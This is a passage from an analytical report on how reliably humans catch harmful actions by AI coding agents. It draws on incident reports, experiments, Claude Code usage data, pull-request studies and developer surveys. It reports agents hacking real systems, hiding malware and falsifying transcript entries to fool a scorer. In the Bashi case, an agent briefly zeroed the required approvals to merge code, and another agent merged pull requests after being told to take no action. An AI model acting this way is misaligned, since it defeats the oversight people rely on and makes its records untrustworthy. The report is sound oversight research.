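These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often reviewers catch harmful actions, because a reviewer who is successfully deceived has nothing to report. The Anthropic incidents went unnoticed for months, the earliest from January to August, and Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anthropic could look because it had kept the transcripts. An open-source maintainer who merges an agent's hidden malware has no transcript to search and may never learn that an agent was involved.

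Public databases have the same gap. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*, the entry for the AISI case, draws on four published reports. A collection of published reports can show what kinds of failure occur, but it omits attempts that nobody publicised. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

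Even a complete log of incidents would not be enough to calculate how often reviewers catch dangerous actions, because that also requires a count of the dangerous actions they had a chance to stop. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model broke into real systems. Those figures give some indication of how often the models attacked under those conditions, but they don't measure how well people catch attacks, since nobody was reviewing the runs as they happened.

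Outside investigators don't always get to examine the human decisions. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, confirm that OpenAI's investigation process was out of scope. OpenAI's staff had missed their three chances to stop the agents by 5 July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the decisions that matter most here. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the independent report, although the investigators say this left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

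The records themselves can be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes they saw were small, and the agents said they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not a human investigator. But a person reading those transcripts would have seen the same false entries.

The first explanation of an incident can also be wrong even when the records are reliable. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

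Another distortion is that people tend to blame the last person who approved something, because that decision is easy to identify. In the Fedora case, this was the maintainer who merged the change. But even after the XZ attack, Fedora had only recommended, not required, a second login step for its most trusted contributors. Its policy on AI-assisted work also held the human contributor fully accountable, which helps little if someone has stolen that contributor's account. At OpenAI, the on-call staff let the run continue, but they were not the ones who had left the company's strongest monitors off. A report that stops at the final approval will overstate how much depended on the reviewer and miss controls that could have made the reviewer's decision unnecessary.

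## Controlled experiments: how often reviewers catch a dangerous action

Unlike incident reports, experiments show how many chances each reviewer had to stop a dangerous action, because the researchers plant it themselves. Measured catch rates range from 3% for one planted flaw to 65% for another. Much of the difference seems to come from what people were reviewing and whether they had a reason to be suspicious.

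### The 1,053-tester study

The largest of these experiments tested permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents it as part of the case for having a classifier check an agent's actions instead of the user. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

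The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that the classifier allowed. These figures imply that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
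| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the person to the classifier would raise the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, while adding the classifier to the person would raise it from 13.6% to 89.6%.

A second reviewer is most useful if they notice what the first one overlooks. These testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed (six of 116). With so few refusals, the true rate for missed commands could plausibly lie anywhere between 2% and 11%, but nothing here suggests that the testers were making up for the classifier's misses. Those commands may have been harder for both people and the classifier to recognize as dangerous.

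The 89.6% is a calculation, not the result of testing people and the classifier together. It assumes people would answer prompts the same way if they knew a classifier was also checking.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The obvious explanation is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers at each stage or say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Even if fatigue explains the whole drop, showing testers fewer prompts would not have prevented most of the failures, because they still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session.

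### What the study can support

With so many testers, sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. It is much less clear how closely the testers resembled ordinary users. They were not working in their own codebases, and a wrong approval had no consequences for them. A developer whose own database is at risk may well read more carefully. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than someone doing ordinary work. The low stakes probably mattered more, but the study doesn't establish that.

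The reviewers' expertise is also uncertain, which matters because someone who can't read a shell command has no good basis for refusing one. Anthropic calls the reviewers "professional testers" in its text but developers in the caption to its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

The study changed only the text of a prompt, so the dangerous command did not arise from the agent's work. A command unrelated to the task should be easier to spot, both for an attentive person and for a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. When a real agent goes wrong, its harmful command often looks like a sensible next step, so both catch rates could be lower in practice.

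Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for this study, which matters because a reviewer who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones but make the agent useless. The classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, but we don't know how much harmless work it would have blocked.

Anthropic, which sells the classifier as part of Claude Code, ran the study, chose the test and published the result in a product announcement. It could, even unintentionally, have picked commands that its classifier handles well. That would not so easily explain why people caught only 13.6%, if the commands were as clearly dangerous as Anthropic says, although the article doesn't list them. The human figure is therefore less open to this suspicion than the classifier's 89%. Willison accepts that a classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he notes that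 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

The study is weak evidence of how well an expert would review a suspicious pull request. A tester saw one command among dozens, had no reason to distrust it and needed to approve prompts to continue the task. A maintainer can leave a pull request open for a week, read the surrounding code, question the author and run it in a sandbox, and usually loses little by refusing. Even so, the maintainer may not have a better catch rate, because malicious code can sit among hundreds of harmless lines, while a destructive command is plainly visible on the screen.

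### Supervising agents that run errands

People can do much better than 13.6% when they approve actions one at a time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The 34 participants who approved or refused every action blocked about 60% of the excessive actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

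Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain the gap. Each of Yan's prompts described the action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies single-line raw commands as the case where users get the least information. More than a third of the assistant's actions in Yan's study were out of bounds, so participants soon had reason to expect trouble. They had also just answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do.

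Some approvals in this experiment were reasonable, too. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68%.

A second group of 44 people received ten prompts each, because a model had approved eight harmless actions for them. Seven of the ten prompts were for out-of-bounds actions. The group blocked 54% of these, despite having fewer interruptions than the first group and a larger share of prompts that deserved a refusal.

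The remaining 35 participants set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, this group blocked only 40% of out-of-bounds actions. Yan recruited some extra people for this group alone, so the comparison is not fully randomised. The group's members felt about as much in control as the other participants, which suggests that feeling in control is a poor guide to how well someone supervises.

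In other experiments, people checked an agent's finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 technology workers, using an agent that browses the web to answer questions. In the second study, participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

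The third study used the same questions to compare an improved version of the list with the agent's ordinary log. Overall accuracy rose from 73% with the log to 77% with the list. But the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole gain came from two fewer false alarms. The new list helped people find errors faster, but it also made those who accepted a wrong answer more confident. They rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.6 with the log.

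*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested deceptive web pages, such as a shop that quietly adds an item to the basket. Twenty-two people each did half of the 16 tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's web agent Operator for the other half. On ten tasks, people avoided the trap more often when supervising than when doing the task themselves. The rates were equal on four tasks and lower for supervisors on two. Much of the supervisors' success was due to Operator, which avoided most of the traps by itself. When tested without a supervisor, Operator had stopped on five pages to ask its user what to do. The supervisors' success rate on those pages ranged from 25% to 82%.

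The supervisors often succeeded without recognising the trap, by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They reported noticing slightly fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone, and several said they had looked only at the item the agent had picked. A supervisor can evidently stop an agent without understanding exactly what is wrong, but only if the agent's behaviour looks odd.

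### Planted flaws in code

In code review experiments, reviewers have more to read and more time to read it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review roughly 140 lines of code for managing staff holidays, and did not mention security. Eighty reviewers received code with an SQL injection flaw, a well-known weakness that lets an attacker insert database commands through an input, and 52 of them (65%) found it. The other 66 received code with a less well-known flaw that also came from improper input validation. The program accepted a negative number, which a user could exploit, and only 14 reviewers (21%) found the problem.

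The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection now found it, as did seven of the 52 who had missed the other flaw. Sixty of the 146 reviewers still missed a flaw in a short piece of code after learning that there was one.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) varied the instructions given to 150 reviewers in a follow-up study, *Less is More*. The code contained two flaws. It wrote users' unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break. Of the 33 reviewers with no special instructions, one found the logging flaw (3%) and seven found the MD5 flaw (21%). Of the 41 asked to focus on security, 19 found the logging flaw (46%) and 25 found the MD5 flaw (61%). Adding a checklist made no significant further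 difference, even when it was a seven-item list written for this particular code change.

Many of the reviewers who missed the flaws could therefore probably have found them, but were looking for something else. One reported concentrating on the code's structure and readability, which is a normal way to review. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) cites earlier research in which only 15% of the changes resulting from code review affected how the program worked, while the rest mostly concerned things like structure and documentation. In the AISI case, Demir's public warning may have shown the maintainer what to look for, as the security instruction did for these 41 reviewers.

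The code flaws in both experiments were ordinary mistakes, not sabotage. An attacker would avoid a flaw as well known as SQL injection and would supply a reassuring explanation, so these rates probably overstate how often an unsuspecting reviewer would catch a deliberate attack from the code alone. But an attacker's behavior outside the code can also raise suspicion, as with the strange replies that eventually exposed the agent in Fedora.

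In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, as they checked an agent's code. Participants asked the agent to write a series of short functions. In 71 cases, the function contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5.

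In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the automatic checks, so laziness doesn't explain most of the failures. Often they chose the wrong check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would have missed the error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero.

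In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, and they fixed it in 26 of those (74%). They fixed it in only two of the other 36. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but they didn't recognise it.

These experiments partly support Monperrus, who calls the assurance from human review of agents' code illusory. The claim fits many of the failures but is too sweeping, because people in the 2022 experiment caught about half of the flaws once they knew to look for security problems.

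### Why people miss what is in front of them

In an experiment Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour. This **vigilance decrement** resembles the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study, although answering prompts is less passive than watching a dial.

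People also tend to miss things that are rare, even when they are not tired. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this **low-prevalence effect** in 2005 by asking people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Someone who almost never finds anything tends to stop searching sooner. Rarity could help explain why Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command per session, did much worse than Yan's participants, who saw seven bad actions out of 18. Dangerous prompts are probably even rarer in ordinary work, which would lower the catch rate further.

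**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to readings on gauges. Some students had an aid that usually alerted them when a response was needed. When the aid failed to alert them, they responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with no aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

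Passing tests seem to have a similar effect on code reviewers. One participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues assumed the solution was correct because the test cases and the automatic check had both passed. People who accepted wrong answers from the web-browsing agent often said its process had seemed reasonable. If users treat a classifier's approval in the same way, they would check less carefully than Anthropic's testers did, and the combined catch rate of 89.6% calculated above is too optimistic.

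### Conditions that raise the catch rate

Telling reviewers to look for security problems is the best-supported improvement and also the easiest to make. Braz and colleagues assigned the instructions independently of reviewers' skill, so the rise in detection from 3% to 46% is hard to attribute to anything else. However, each reviewer did only one review, and no one has shown that the instruction would still work on the hundredth pull request.

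Knowledge of the subject matters too. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects in agent-written code, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. But people who regularly delegated long tasks to AI agents were not measurably better at catching the agents' mistakes.

Feedback appears to help. Halfway through the session, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their first three solutions had done. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants didn't check more often in the second half, but they chose better tests and interpreted the results better. Practice may account for part of the improvement. One participant suspected a trap in the questions after learning of a failure, so the feedback may also have worked by making people suspicious.

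Suspicion may not last, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone supervising a capable agent, which produces long runs of correct work between mistakes.

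Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference is harder to interpret, because some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect. But participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect (62% compared with 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking. A developer might spend ten minutes reviewing an important pull request, but could not do so for every command from an agent that runs hundreds a day.

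## Usage records and surveys: how people review agents in daily work

Companies and researchers have studied ordinary use by counting what people approve, reject and skip, and by asking developers how they work. These records and surveys can't show what share of dangerous actions reviewers stop, because nobody plants such actions in ordinary use to test them. But they cover far more people than any experiment, and those people were working on their own projects.

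### Permission prompts, plans and ways around them

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests many users approve prompts by reflex.

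The approval rate can't show how carefully users review an agent's actions. Suppose an agent asks a user for permission 1,000 times, and 20 of those requests are for actions the user should refuse. An attentive user refuses those 20, plus ten harmless ones out of preference, and approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average stops fewer than one of the 20 bad actions. Telling these two users apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous, and usage records don't contain that information.

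Users reject plans much more often, 39% of the time. Plans are in ordinary language, so users can see when one won't do what they want without knowing any shell commands. But part of the gap probably has nothing to do with attention. Users have more reasons to reject a plan, such as disliking the design, and those who ask for a plan have already decided to look at it. The 39% is good evidence that people use plans to steer agents, but it doesn't show how many dangerous plans they catch.

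Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule letting the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Such a rule can be narrow, such as one that allows only the project's tests, but few users wrote only narrow rules. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. An agent with that permission can delete files or send them elsewhere by writing a few lines of Python, so the rule removes most of the protection that prompts for shell commands offer. The share of users with their own rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

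A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Some of these probably ran in a sandbox, where skipping prompts is less dangerous, but Anthropic's figures don't separate them. At some point, 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people still see.

Experienced users check fewer actions individually. According to The Decoder's report on a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interrupting is also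 the only way to object to a working agent once the approval prompts are off. It is a poor defence against a single quick command, which may finish before the user reads it.

### Harm in sessions that people supervised

Anthropic has also tried to measure whether manual approval prevents harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode, where a classifier checks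 the actions. The gap appeared at every severity level tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so the percentages don't show which mode is safer overall. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, about six manual sessions and about seven auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, and auto mode would have no advantage. Auto mode is safer overall only if the systems flag its sessions less than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

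Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. Developers working on live systems may have kept manual approval because the stakes were higher. If so, the manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both checks worked equally well. The opposite bias is also possible, if people switched to auto mode for their longest and riskiest tasks.

"Manually approved" may also be misleading. A user in manual mode with a broad rule allowing Python commands never sees many of the agent's commands, whereas auto mode sets such rules aside and sends those commands to the classifier. Because such rules are common, some of the harm in the manual group probably came from commands that no person reviewed. If so, the comparison is a fair test of manual mode as people use it, but not of human review itself.

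The grading adds further uncertainty because a model judged both how serious the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Anthropic doesn't say whether people checked the grades or whether the model could tell which mode a session had used. The comparison does show that serious, unrequested harm occurred in sessions nominally under a person's control. Its result points in the same direction as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, but it's much weaker evidence about how the two modes compare.

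### How people review agents' pull requests

Pull requests in open-source projects leave a public record, so outside researchers can study them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub projects. It found that 61% received no review and that AI agents alone reviewed most of the rest.

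Much of this has to do with which projects use agents. The researchers also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects, where the difference in how often people took part almost disappeared. The table shows their counts as shares of all pull requests in each group.

| | No review | AI only | Person only | Person and AI | Any person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' pull requests, all projects (33,596) | 61.4% | 22.7% | 3.9% | 12.0% | 15.9% |
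| Agents' pull requests, shared projects (9,616) | 28.9% | 41.0% | 5.7% | 24.4% | 30.1% |
| People's pull requests, shared projects (5,574) | 34.5% | 34.7% | 16.5% | 14.3% | 30.8% |

In the shared projects, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of pull requests, whether an agent or a human had written them. But people reviewed other people's work without AI help almost three times as often as they reviewed agents' work that way. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. The remaining comments include brief ones like "thanks", so counting them all overstates how much checking took place.

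The missing reviews are harder to interpret, because a developer who asks an agent for a change may read it before the pull request exists, then merge it without leaving a comment. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. The share was 80% among those with no review or comment, while those with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. Six minutes is enough to read a three-line fix, but a developer who merges several hundred lines that quickly has either read them elsewhere or not read them properly.

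Developers seem to let many agent changes through almost at once and discuss others at length. This split helps explain two findings that seem to conflict. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than people's, but that those from four of the five agents studied also draw more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

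Projects may be choosing sensibly which agent changes to merge without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that sometimes merge without review. For agents' pull requests, the share merged unreviewed was 69% for changes to tests, 41% for reorganised code and 25% for bug fixes. For people's pull requests, it ranged only from 8% to 14%. The study suggests that projects decide which agent changes to review by how risky they look. The overall share of agent pull requests merged without review also fell steadily over the period studied. Choosing by apparent risk works reasonably well for honest mistakes, but an attacker could hide something harmful in a change that looks routine.

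Review records and waiting times vary widely between agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied the same 33,596 agent pull requests alongside 4,027 from people. Review records existed for 51% of the pull requests from GitHub's Copilot but only 5% of those from Codex, which supplied about two-thirds of the agent total. Among pull requests that people reviewed, the median wait for a first review was 12.6 hours for Claude Code and one to four hours for the other agents. Claude Code's changes were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines, compared with fewer than 100 for every other group.

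Kraishan also found that projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's merged changes within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of people's and 12.5% of Copilot's. Codex therefore had the lowest reversal rate, even though it had the fewest reviews of any agent. Review may still have helped, because developers probably gave Codex smaller or clearer tasks, and a hidden security flaw can stay in a project for years without being reverted. The data also end in July 2025, so they don't cover the agents that people use now.

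The number of rejected pull requests is also a poor measure of how often reviewers catch problems. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found 480 rejected pull requests among agents' attempts to make software run faster. Of these, 37% closed within a day and contained no text written by a human. A maintainer may have spotted a problem and said nothing, or may just not have wanted the change. Some rejections involved no human decision, because the agent Devin closes its own pull requests after a week of inactivity.

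### A company whose reviewers could not keep up

The public pull requests provide little information about companies, where colleagues usually have to approve each other's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the target ten months later, and by then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

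The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company began approving some pull requests automatically.

The median reviewer continued to leave written comments on about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently had a fixed amount of attention and met the extra demand by approving without comment. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-labelled ones were no less likely than others to get a human review, so the decline affected the whole workload.

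The company did not later revert a larger share of changes, and developers did not have to make noticeably more follow-up fixes. This is the best evidence here that a company can cut back human review without an immediate fall in quality. However, He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and incidents. They also can't separate the effect of less human review from that of much more automated review. If reviewers mainly protect against rare disasters, two years of data from one company could easily include no such disasters.

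### Approvals that an agent filed under a person's name

All of these counts are based on the assumption that an approval from a person's account came from that person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how it protects customers' data, and needed to show who had approved each change.

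From 3 October 2026, GitHub blocked any merge into Bashi's main code unless a test had passed and an account other than the author's had approved it. Over the next two weeks, 263 pull requests went through, excluding routine bot updates, and all of them met the rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also showed signs of an agent's work, though GitHub's record showed one person checking another's code.

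Anywhere from zero to all 71 of these changes could have been merged without a human decision. Manji sometimes made the decision and had an agent pass it on, and at other times told an agent to review the change critically and decide. Manji kept no record of which was which, and GitHub stores only the account that approved. The transcripts of the agents' sessions show that an agent examined the code beforehand, but not whether Manji read it.

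The other 192 approvals came from the accounts of the company's two engineers, and AI was involved in some of those too. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, after which the engineer checks their findings and decides. This is still human review, but an engineer who mostly checks the agents' findings could miss whatever the agents missed.

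Sharing an account also let the agents change the rule itself. On 29 September, before the rule was consistently in force, an agent's script reduced the required number of approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests. The team learned of the merges from a routine query, not from the agent's report.

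Bashi is one small company, and Manji was studying a system Manji had built. Nobody knows how common the practice is elsewhere. But the large studies of pull requests identify people mainly by their accounts, so any agents working this way would be counted as human reviewers. The figure of 16% of agent pull requests with some human review could therefore be too high, although it also leaves out people who read the code without leaving a record.

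### What developers say they do

Researchers can use surveys to learn about reading that leaves no trace in usage records. Wu and colleagues collected their 203 responses in August and September 2026, through social media, referrals and a paid research platform. They discarded almost two-thirds of submissions, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast.

About half of the respondents (105 people) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. They were apparently not much more careful than other respondents about their agents' actions. Among them, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

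The 61% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because it includes anyone who often approved at least one of the survey's seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share of all respondents who did this ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Quick approval can also be reasonable when an action is familiar and low-risk.

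Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than others did.

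Developers usually stepped in because the agent was doing the wrong job. In the survey, 65% said they intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, 54% because its approach was wrong or overcomplicated, and 51% because it made changes beyond the request. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command, though such commands may be rarer than misunderstandings. The survey results fit the Claude Code records, where users often rejected plans but seldom refused individual commands.

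The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues help explain how developers get through more code than they can read. Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some skimmed the output for anything odd. Developers tended to trust the agent when the subject was unfamiliar. One said of a feature they had released, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." That would count as a thorough review in a survey or usage record, but the feature was written in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier.

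Another interviewee insisted on reading and approving every line of serious work, because colleagues would rely on an explanation of how it worked. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Most said they never actively watched the agent's reasoning as it worked. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers were mostly giving agents small tasks. Watching may have become more common since, as tasks have grown longer. In the 2026 survey, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary.

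In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 people, nearly all of whom had at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen said a leading concern was subtle bugs getting through review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at important milestones, and two more wanted to hear from it only if something risky or unexpected happened.

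Hedwig is a coding agent that learns when to ask for approval from each developer's past decisions. This could reduce pointless prompts, but it relies on those decisions having been careful. In tests with invented histories, Hedwig inferred that a developer wanted fewer check-ins when the approval rate was 90% or more. Claude Code users overall approve 97% of prompts, so a system like this could mistake approval fatigue for trust and remove some of the remaining checks. Hedwig does let developers set firm limits that its learning can't override.

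### Comparing the answers with the records

Developers report more supervision than appears in usage records. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions. Most respondents used Claude Code, where about half of command-line users had rules that let an agent run almost anything without asking. Some developers may require approval in principle but have forgotten how much is allowed by a rule they wrote months ago for Python commands. The survey included no question about such rules.

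About half of the respondents said they carefully review most or all of the code, but a person left a review on only 16% of the agent pull requests in the public data. Differences between the two sources could explain some of the gap. People who answer a half-hour survey about supervising agents may care more about it than most, the public data are a year older, and private reading leaves no record. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 68% of pull requests still had a human review at the end, but only 21% had one with a written comment, so the review rate there depends heavily on what counts as a review.

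Half of the survey respondents admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Only 20% kept a log of agent actions or audited them. The other 80% would find it hard to trace a harmful action later if it had been approved at the prompt and left no trace in the code.

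### Where review still changes the outcome

People still stop dangerous actions. To test its classifier on real examples, Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In some cases an employee had refused the action, and in others it was flagged afterwards, but Anthropic doesn't say how many there were of each. The company's internal log includes one incident in which an agent deleted branches of a shared project after misreading an instruction, and another in which an agent tried to change the structure of a live database.

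Users also stop agents that have gone off course. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, describes a user who asked for an update to a project's introductory file. The agent started running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. A user who knew the task could see this mistake at a glance, without technical insight.

The two engineers at Bashi told Manji when their code reviews had mattered. One had run a new test five times and seen it fail three times, although the automatic check had passed, and the team fixed the problem before merging. The other said that review helped when it involved trying the change on something outside the code, such as extreme input values. Both found it much less useful to read a change in isolation or to confirm what the automatic tests had already shown. This is a very small sample, and both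 engineers report to Manji, but Demir also ran the suspicious code in the AISI case.

Similarly, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the line-by-line differences in agents' code were less likely to allow four of the more serious kinds of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. The habit of inspecting code changes may carry over to approval prompts, or the same people may just be careful about both.

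A problem can get through even after a reviewer catches it if the system doesn't act on the reviewer's comments. On 16 October, one of Bashi's engineers approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise look valid when it wasn't. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix.

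## Tests of the alternatives: sandboxes, classifiers and AI reviewers

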